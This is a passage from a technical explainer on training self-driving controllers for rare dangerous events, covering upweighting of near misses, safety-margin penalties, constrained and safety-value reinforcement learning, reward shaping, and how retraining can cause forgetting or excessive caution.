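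Over 10,000 moments, the controller brakes in about 7 more of the 100 near misses and about 690 more of the 9,900 ordinary moments. It still fails to brake in 87% of near misses. Extra weight on near misses is therefore a poor remedy for a controller that lacks the information to recognise danger, for example because its camera cannot see around a parked van.

The result is much better if the controller can sometimes recognise danger. Suppose a warning sign, such as a pedestrian turning toward the road, is visible in 80% of near misses and 5% of other moments.

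| What the controller can recognise | Weight on near misses | Brakes in near misses | Brakes in other moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Nothing | 10 | 12.8% | 12.8% |
| The warning sign | 1 | 14% | 5.8% |
| The warning sign | 10 | 47% | 9.3% |
| Every near miss | 1 or 10 | 90% | 5% |

In the last row, the weight does not change the final controller, although it may help training reach that controller sooner. Upweighting changes the final behaviour most when the controller has some evidence of danger but not enough to be sure. Better sensors would improve both columns, whereas a higher weight improves one and worsens the other.

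More braking in ordinary traffic is sometimes right. When the warning sign appears, the chance that the moment is a near miss is about 14%. If failing to brake when necessary is more than about six times as harmful as braking needlessly, the car should brake every time it sees the sign. Hitting a pedestrian certainly exceeds that ratio, but the harm from needless braking depends on how hard the car brakes, and a needless emergency stop can cause a crash from behind. A tenfold weight makes an error in a near miss count ten times as much in training as the same error elsewhere. Builders should choose the weight with these harms in mind, because one chosen only to reduce noise may be far too high or too low.

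The weight has a simpler side effect on a program that predicts danger. If near misses had weight $w$ in training and the program gives a probability $p'$, the probability in ordinary traffic is

$$p = \frac{p'}{p' + w(1-p')}$$

With a tenfold weight, a prediction of 50% corresponds to a true chance of about 9%. Builders can correct for this after training and still benefit from the less noisy updates. A controller that outputs steering and acceleration directly has no equally simple correction. Its builders could lower the weights toward their natural values late in training, though the rare examples would then become rare again.

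Higher weights also make the data set less informative overall. The table shows a standard measure of this, the number of evenly weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted set.

| Weight on near misses | Share of training | Braking rate if the controller cannot tell | Effective size of a million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 7.5% | 963,000 |
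| 10 | 9.2% | 12.8% | 597,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 48% | 39,000 |

At a weight of 100, half of the training depends on 10,000 near misses, and a controller that cannot recognise danger brakes almost half the time. Both effects are small at a weight of 3, but that weight also does less to offset the rarity of near misses.

### When one fix breaks another skill

Liu and Feng's argument for ignoring uneventful examples requires the gradients of those examples to average zero, or in practice nearly zero. This is usually true for attacking vehicles, because a moment when no crash is possible contains little information about how to cause one.

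The tested car is different because it also has to stay in its lane, stop at lights and keep a steady speed. The condition may hold at first for a controller that already does these things well, since it has little left to learn from ordinary traffic. But training on critical moments changes the controller's parameters, which may make its ordinary driving worse. The gradients from ordinary driving examples would then no longer be zero, and they would push the controller back toward the lost skill. If the builders have removed those examples, the training won't correct the damage.

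Consider a controller with one adjustable setting, $x$. Ordinary driving is best at $x=0$ and dangerous moments at $x=1$, and in each case the loss is the squared distance from the best setting. If dangerous moments have a share $m$ of the training weight, the total loss is

$$(1-m)\,x^2 + m\,(1-x)^2$$

which is lowest at $x = m$.

| Weight on dangerous moments | Loss in ordinary driving | Loss in dangerous moments |
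|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 9.2% | 0.008 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

Putting 9.2% of the training weight on dangerous moments cuts the loss in those moments by 18% and adds less than a hundredth to the loss in ordinary driving. Each further improvement in dangerous moments adds more to the ordinary-driving loss. This favors keeping dangerous examples a small share of the training when the controller already drives well, and raising that share gradually.

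A real network has many settings, so it may not have to compromise as much. It can learn one response for ordinary traffic and another for emergencies if its inputs distinguish them. Rempe and colleagues built this separation into their planner by giving it a separate group of settings for dangerous moments.

A team needs separate tests for skills that the new training was not meant to change, because an overall score can hide forgetting. These tests should include ordinary driving and the dangers that earlier training taught the controller to handle, and the team should keep the test episodes out of the training data.

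These tests will usually show the drawbacks of upweighting long before its benefits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in braking from 5.9% to 12.8%, a team needs about 270 independent moments from each version of the controller. Detecting a fall in crashes from 2 to 1 in 100,000 runs with the same probability takes about 2.4 million ordinary runs of each version. A team that relies on ordinary test drives may therefore abandon a useful weight because the car brakes too often, without learning how many crashes the weight would have prevented. Rare-event simulation can make it practical to measure the change in crashes, if the team can trust the simulator.

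## Rewarding and penalising safety margins

A reward that penalises only collisions gives the same score to a car that passes a cyclist with two centimetres to spare as to one that passes with two metres. Upweighting the closer pass makes the controller train on it more often, but the pass still counts as a success. The controller's builders have to change the reward to make it prefer the wider pass.

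Suppose a car can squeeze past a parked van or take a detour. Squeezing past ends in a collision once in 1,000 attempts, and a collision loses the controller 1,000 points, so the expected loss is 1 point. The detour always loses it 5 points because it takes longer. A well-trained controller will squeeze past. If the builders add a penalty for every close pass, the expected loss from squeezing past becomes 1 point plus the penalty, and any penalty above 4 points makes the detour the better choice.

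### Penalties for getting close

The simplest penalty grows as clearance shrinks:

$$r'_t = r_t - w\,\max(0,\ m - d_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $d_t$ is the clearance, $m$ is the clearance at which the penalty starts and $w$ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is a form of reward shaping, which adds terms to the reward so that the controller gets a learning signal before the final outcome. A penalty on time to collision (TTC) works the same way.

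Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so the total penalty also depends on how long the car stays close. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each tenth of a second beside the van, which is 5 metres long. A car that passes at 2.5 metres a second loses 20 points, while a car that passes at 10 metres a second loses only 5, although the faster pass is more dangerous. Builders can avoid this by applying the penalty once per episode, based on the smallest clearance, and by requiring more clearance at higher speeds.

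### Learning what to fear

A designer may not know which distances are dangerous. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a second network to predict danger and used its output as the penalty. Their method addresses a problem with deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward each action will lead to. As such a controller improves, catastrophes disappear from its recent experience. Further training then erodes the network's estimates of how bad they are, and the controller starts causing them again, however large the original penalty was.

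The second network, the fear model, learns from two stores of states. Whenever an episode ends in catastrophe, the last few states before it go into the danger store, and earlier states go into the safe store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius. Half of each training batch comes from each store, so the fear model keeps seeing danger states after the controller has stopped visiting them. The controller then trains toward

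$$y = r + \max_{a} Q(s', a) - \lambda F(s')$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $Q$ is the estimated future reward, $F$ is the fear model's output between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In one test, a player earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but fell off if it went too far. An ordinary deep Q-network learned to stay on the hill but later began walking off it again. With the fear model, every controller stopped falling within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried replacing the fear model with more frequent sampling of catastrophic states, but this did no better than the ordinary network. This is small but direct evidence that a penalty can be more effective than upweighting.

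The fear radius has to be long enough for the controller to react. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, a fear model trained with a short radius sometimes gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score but left the number of deaths about the same, so a penalty for danger doesn't always make a controller safer.

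Danger states make up half of the fear model's training data but are much rarer in use, so its score is higher than the real chance of danger. Upweighting rare events in training has this effect on any predictor.

Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce ordinary reward. If the best policy without the penalty spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in danger states, its penalties would average at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ per step. The best policy under the new reward must do at least as well after penalties, so it loses at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ of ordinary reward per step. This limit is reassuring only when good driving rarely involves danger states. In the van example, the best policy without a penalty squeezes past every time. With a penalty of 6, the limit is therefore 6 points, and the actual loss is 4.

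A predicted probability also leaves out how bad the collision would be and how reliable the prediction is. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, included both in a cost for small drones and model cars:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda_{\text{coll}}\, v^2 \cdot L\big(\mu + \lambda_{\text{std}}\,\sigma\big), \qquad L(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-y}}$$

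where $v$ is speed, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the raw scores from a set of networks. A mean score of −3 gives a collision probability of 4.7%. If the networks disagree, with a standard deviation of 2, and the caution setting $\lambda_{\text{std}}$ is 1, the cost uses 27% instead. Tripling the speed multiplies the cost by nine. The robot therefore moves slowly in unfamiliar places, has its early collisions at low speed, and speeds up as the networks come to agree. It will also slow down in a place that is unfamiliar but perfectly safe.

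### Setting a limit instead of a price

Builders often find it easier to say how many close passes they will accept than how many points each one should cost. They can then train the controller to

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le \ell$$

A common method turns the limit $\ell$ into a penalty. During training, the penalty rises while the controller exceeds the limit and falls when the controller is below it.

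Suppose the limit allows one close pass for every ten trips past the van. The penalty settles at 4 points, where a close pass and a detour lose the same number of points on average, and the controller makes a close pass on 10% of trips. Before penalties, it loses an average of 4.6 points per trip. If the limit were instead 5 collisions in 10,000 trips, the controller could make a close pass on half of its trips, which has the same effect as raising the points lost in a collision from 1,000 to 5,000.

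The limit on close passes is much easier to enforce than the limit on collisions, because a few hundred trips are enough to estimate how often close passes happen. Even if the car made a close pass on every trip, 1,000 trips would produce only about one collision, too few to show whether the controller meets a limit of 5 collisions in 10,000 trips.

Because either limit applies to an average, a controller could make all its permitted close passes outside one school and still comply. The builders may therefore need separate limits for different places or road users.

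### Keeping the worst margin

A sum of rewards can make up for one terrible moment with many good ones. A safety value function keeps only the worst margin on the path ahead. If $g(s)$ is the safety margin in state $s$, positive when safe, and $s_a$ is the state that follows action $a$, then

$$V(s) = \min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s_a)\big\}$$

*CrossSafe* (2026) uses an equation of this form. The maximum assumes the driver takes the best action available. A positive value means the driver can stay safe from here on, and a negative value means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The taxiing aircraft map in the section on counterexamples shows the same kind of value, but for a fixed controller over ten seconds.

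Methods that solve such equations on a grid become impractical beyond about five continuous state variables, according to Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted the problem to reinforcement learning and tested it on simulated systems with up to 18. Their discounted safety Bellman equation is

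$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma\,\min\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(s_a)\big\}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1 and acts like the chance that the episode continues for another step.

Consider a car rolling toward a wall, with three states. In the state Far, it has a margin of 3 and can either stop there or carry on. In Near, it has a margin of 1 but is going too fast to stop. In Contact, the margin is −1 and the episode stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values are:

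- Contact: $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times (-1) = -1$
- Near: $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times \min(1, -1) = -0.8$
- Far, if the car carries on: $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \min(3, -0.8) = -0.42$
- Far, if the car stops: $V = 0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times \min(3, V)$, so $V = 3$

The best action in Far is to stop, so Far has a value of 3. Near has a negative value because the car can no longer avoid the wall, even though it has not touched anything yet.

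Without the discount, learning can get stuck. Suppose training starts with a guess of 0 for Far. The undiscounted equation gives $\min\{3, \max(0, -1)\} = 0$, so the guess never changes. The discounted equation gives 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.81, and each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 3. This kind of update, called a contraction, leads to the same answer from any starting guess.

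Discounting can also make a doomed state look safe. If the car's brakes have failed, it has to carry on from Far, and these are the values:

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Near | Far, with failed brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.42 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.94 |
| No discount | −1 | −1 |

At $\gamma = 0.5$, Far has a positive value although the car is certain to crash. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted versions change what the original safety calculation means. The usual remedy is to raise $\gamma$ toward 1 during training.

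One-step training also passes information about a crash back only one state per update, which is slow when the mistake came many steps earlier. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train on the worst margin seen over a random number of steps, averaging about 100 before capping in their main setting. They used this to predict whether humanoid robots would fall or be hit by an obstacle, and report better estimates of both the safe region and the margin than with one-step training. The learned function evaluates an existing controller, so engineers can use it as a warning system without changing the reward.

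A safety value function is a poor objective by itself. In the wall example, the best policy under it is to stop at Far forever. Hsu and colleagues point out that a robot can usually stay safe by never moving, and they extend the equation to count a state as good only if the robot can also reach its goal from there. Their version errs toward caution at any discount, since the robot can succeed from every state counted as good.

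The value is also a distance and doesn't measure likelihood. If the model of the car's motion has no randomness, passing the van with 20 centimetres to spare has a positive value and counts as safe. The builders still have to decide how much margin the car needs for errors in steering and perception.

### Shaping that leaves the best choice alone

Sometimes builders want a signal before the crash without changing which action is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi$, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra

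$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the extra rewards add up to the negative of the starting state's potential, whatever the controller did in between.

If the gap beside the van has a potential of −6 and every other state has a potential of 0, with no discount, the car loses 6 points when it enters the gap. It regains them when it leaves or collides, because a collision ends the episode in a state with zero potential. Squeezing past still has an expected penalty of 1 and remains better than the detour. Penalising the car as soon as it enters the gap can speed up learning, but it won't make a fully trained controller leave more room.

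Extra rewards can have unintended effects if they don't cancel out when the controller returns to where it started. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) retells a well-known example in which a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding toward its goal but not penalised for riding away, and learned to ride in circles. A car rewarded whenever its clearance increased could similarly collect reward by repeatedly approaching an obstacle and backing away.

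Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct shaping that lacks this guarantee. The penalties on clearance and predicted danger also lack it. They are meant to change the best choice, so their designers need a reason to think the original one was wrong.

### When the best choice should change

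One good reason to penalise small margins is that the simulator understates the risk. The detour becomes the better choice once the chance of a collision exceeds 5 in 1,000. If the real chance is 6 in 1,000 and the simulator puts it at 1 in 1,000, a controller trained without a penalty will squeeze past when it should take the detour. The right penalty is the expected loss that the simulator leaves out, which is 5 points here. Correcting the simulator would be better, but builders often know that it understates the risk without knowing exactly how. It may omit gusts of wind, or van doors that open suddenly.

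A controller can make the same mistake in an accurate simulator if it has too little experience. At a collision chance of 6 in 1,000, a controller that has tried the tight pass 100 times has a 55% chance of never having hit anything, so it may treat the pass as risk-free. More simulated runs would eventually correct this, and designers can then lower the penalty.

The other good reason for a penalty is that a close pass can be harmful in itself. A car that passes a cyclist at speed with 30 centimetres to spare may frighten the cyclist, make them swerve, or stop them from cycling on that road again. If this harm is worth 5 points, the total harm of the pass is 6 points, even if the collision risk in the simulator is exactly right. The penalty is then part of what the builders want and should stay after training has finished. A potential would be unsuitable because it would give back the 5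 points as soon as the cyclist was behind the car. Passing a parked van with the same clearance deserves a smaller penalty because it doesn't cause this harm.

### What changing the reward has done to driving

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, trained a driving controller in realistic 3D reconstructions of busy streets. The reward penalised hitting moving or fixed objects, and also drifting too far from the human driver's path or heading. The drift penalties discourage leaving a safe corridor and can apply well before a collision. The team tested each version in 337 reconstructions held out of training.

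| Training | Collision ratio |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty for moving objects only | 17.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, all penalties except moving objects | 23.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all four penalties | 8.9% |

All the reinforcement-learning versions in the table kept some imitation training. Adding the other three penalties to the one for moving objects reduced the number of scenes with collisions from about 58 to 30. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large in the test scenes, though retraining the same version might give a somewhat different figure.

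The penalties achieved this only in combination with training terms that showed the controller which way to change, such as slowing down when the collision was ahead. With all four penalties but none of these terms, the collision ratio was 24.9%, no better than imitation. The average distance from the human path rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.257, and changes in acceleration became more abrupt. The results include no measure of progress, so they can't show whether the safer controller also drove more slowly. The recorded traffic also didn't react to the car.

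Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, show that retraining a controller for safety can go very badly. Their original controller drove safely in 1,464 of 1,708 scenarios and collided or left the road in the other 244. They used reinforcement learning to retrain all of its parameters on scenarios in which it had been unsafe. They also tried a gated method that left the original controller unchanged and added a correction only when a learned predictor indicated that the car was heading into danger and could still recover.

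| | Original | Retrained | Gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | | 111 of 244 | 117 of 244 |
| Safe scenarios that stayed safe | | 871 of 1,464 | 1,451 of 1,464 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Retraining fixed nearly half of the original failures, but the total number of failures almost tripled. Efficiency improved while the scores for risk, comfort and compliance fell, so the car had not become too cautious. The choice of training data may have contributed more to these problems than the reward did, because retraining used only scenarios that had gone wrong, whereas the RAD controller continued to train on ordinary human driving.

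In the scenarios that had been safe, the gated correction was active 1.2% of the time, and the average driving scores, including efficiency, changed by less than half a point out of 100. When the controller already drives well, this seems a better way to use a danger signal than a penalty in the reward, which can change the controller's behaviour everywhere. However, the correction depends on the predictor, and more than half of the original failures remained.

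In one scenario, the safe correction was to speed up. The original controller was slowing for a red light when it collided with a car that pulled into its path from the side. The corrected car accelerated from 7.3 to 8.2 metres a second and passed with 53 centimetres to spare. The other car followed its recorded path, whereas a real driver might have braked and made the acceleration unnecessary. Still, the case shows that a general penalty on speed can cause a collision, and that a signal based only on collisions may conflict with other rules, such as stopping at a red light.

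### How caution becomes excessive

A controller that accepts half a second to spare in the left turn needs a four-second gap in the oncoming traffic, and one that insists on two seconds to spare needs five and a half. Suppose oncoming cars arrive at random, one every two seconds on average. The average wait for a long enough gap is

$$\frac{e^{q\tau} - 1 - q\tau}{q}$$

where $q$ is the number of cars per second and $\tau$ is the gap the controller needs.

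| Time to spare | Gap needed | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4.0 s | 9 s |
| 2 s | 5.5 s | 24 s |
| 4 s | 7.5 s | 76 s |
| 6 s | 9.5 s | 220 s |

The wait for a gap in traffic grows roughly exponentially with the safety margin, so a margin that adds almost no delay on a quiet road can make the car block a busy one. Drivers stuck behind it may then overtake dangerously, a risk that the car's own clearance and TTC don't measure. A two-second margin may be well worth another 15 seconds of waiting, but a six-second margin almost certainly isn't worth the much longer wait it requires.

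Penalising only gaps narrower than a fixed margin limits this problem, because the controller gains nothing by widening the gap beyond that margin. Builders can also penalise waiting. In either case, they should report progress alongside collisions, since a car can avoid every collision in a junction by never entering it.

### When the margin becomes the target

Controller B, from the section on success rates, made about 23 passes under 0.4 metres in every 1,000 runs and had a collision chance of 4 in 10,000, or one collision for every 57 close passes. If its builders penalised passes under 0.4 metres and retraining cut them to 2 in every 1,000 runs, the collision chance would be about 3.5 in 100,000, assuming the ratio of collisions to close passes stayed the same.

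The ratio may have changed during training. If half of B's collisions came from failures to detect the obstacle, a penalty on clearance would prevent few of them, because the controller can't keep its distance from something it hasn't detected. The chance of a collision would then be at least 20 in 100,000, almost six times the forecast. B would have one collision for every ten close passes instead of one for every 57.

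Training also changes the distribution of passing distances. A controller that is penalised for passing closer than 0.4 metres, but not for passing farther away, may learn to pass just above the limit, at 0.41 metres for example. If its passes cluster there, a tail fitted to them with extreme value theory would no longer describe how passes become rarer closer to contact. A smooth penalty reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

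A controller can also reduce a time-to-collision (TTC) penalty without driving more safely. If it steers the car so that the predicted paths just miss each other, TTC becomes infinite even when the clearance is 10 centimetres. If the builders compute clearance from the controller's own list of detected objects and train its perception on the same reward, the controller can also avoid the penalty by failing to detect an obstacle.

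The measured margins still show how much clearance the car left in the test runs. If close passes are harmful in themselves, a car that used to pass cyclists at 30 centimetres and now passes them at a metre has improved. The added clearance is weaker evidence that the car will crash less often, because the builders trained it directly on clearance and not on everything else that used to go with it.

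Builders can test the controller on measures they kept out of the reward. If they trained on clearance, they can check post-encroachment time, how hard other drivers had to brake, and how often the controller missed an object that a second sensor detected. The last check would have exposed B's remaining fault. Measures that share a formula or inputs with the rewarded one are less useful, since training may have distorted them all in the same way.

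Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, trained a planner to predict simulated safety, efficiency and comfort scores, defined by the NAVSIM benchmark, for a fixed list of four-second paths. They kept 200 of 1,902 generated collision scenes for testing and report a 56% improvement in planning performance in collision-prone scenes. Held-out scenes can show that a planner hasn't just memorised its training scenes, but they can't show that the scores still track crashes. A high NAVSIM score is weak evidence that they do when the planner was trained on NAVSIM's scores.

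The most direct check is to count collisions again after retraining, using rare-event simulation if they are too rare for plain simulation, and recalculate the number of close passes per collision. For B, the fall from 57 to ten would reveal the problem. At 20 collisions in 100,000 runs, plain simulation would need about 100,000 runs to estimate the new collision rate to within roughly 22%.

Held-out measures also become less reliable if a team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally safe and the measure has a standard error of 10%. The version with the best result will look about 19% better than average through luck alone. If the team releases that version and cites the same result as evidence of its safety, it has used the measure as a target, even though the measure was never part of the reward. The team therefore needs at least one measure and one set of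 scenarios that it does not consult until it has chosen the version to release.
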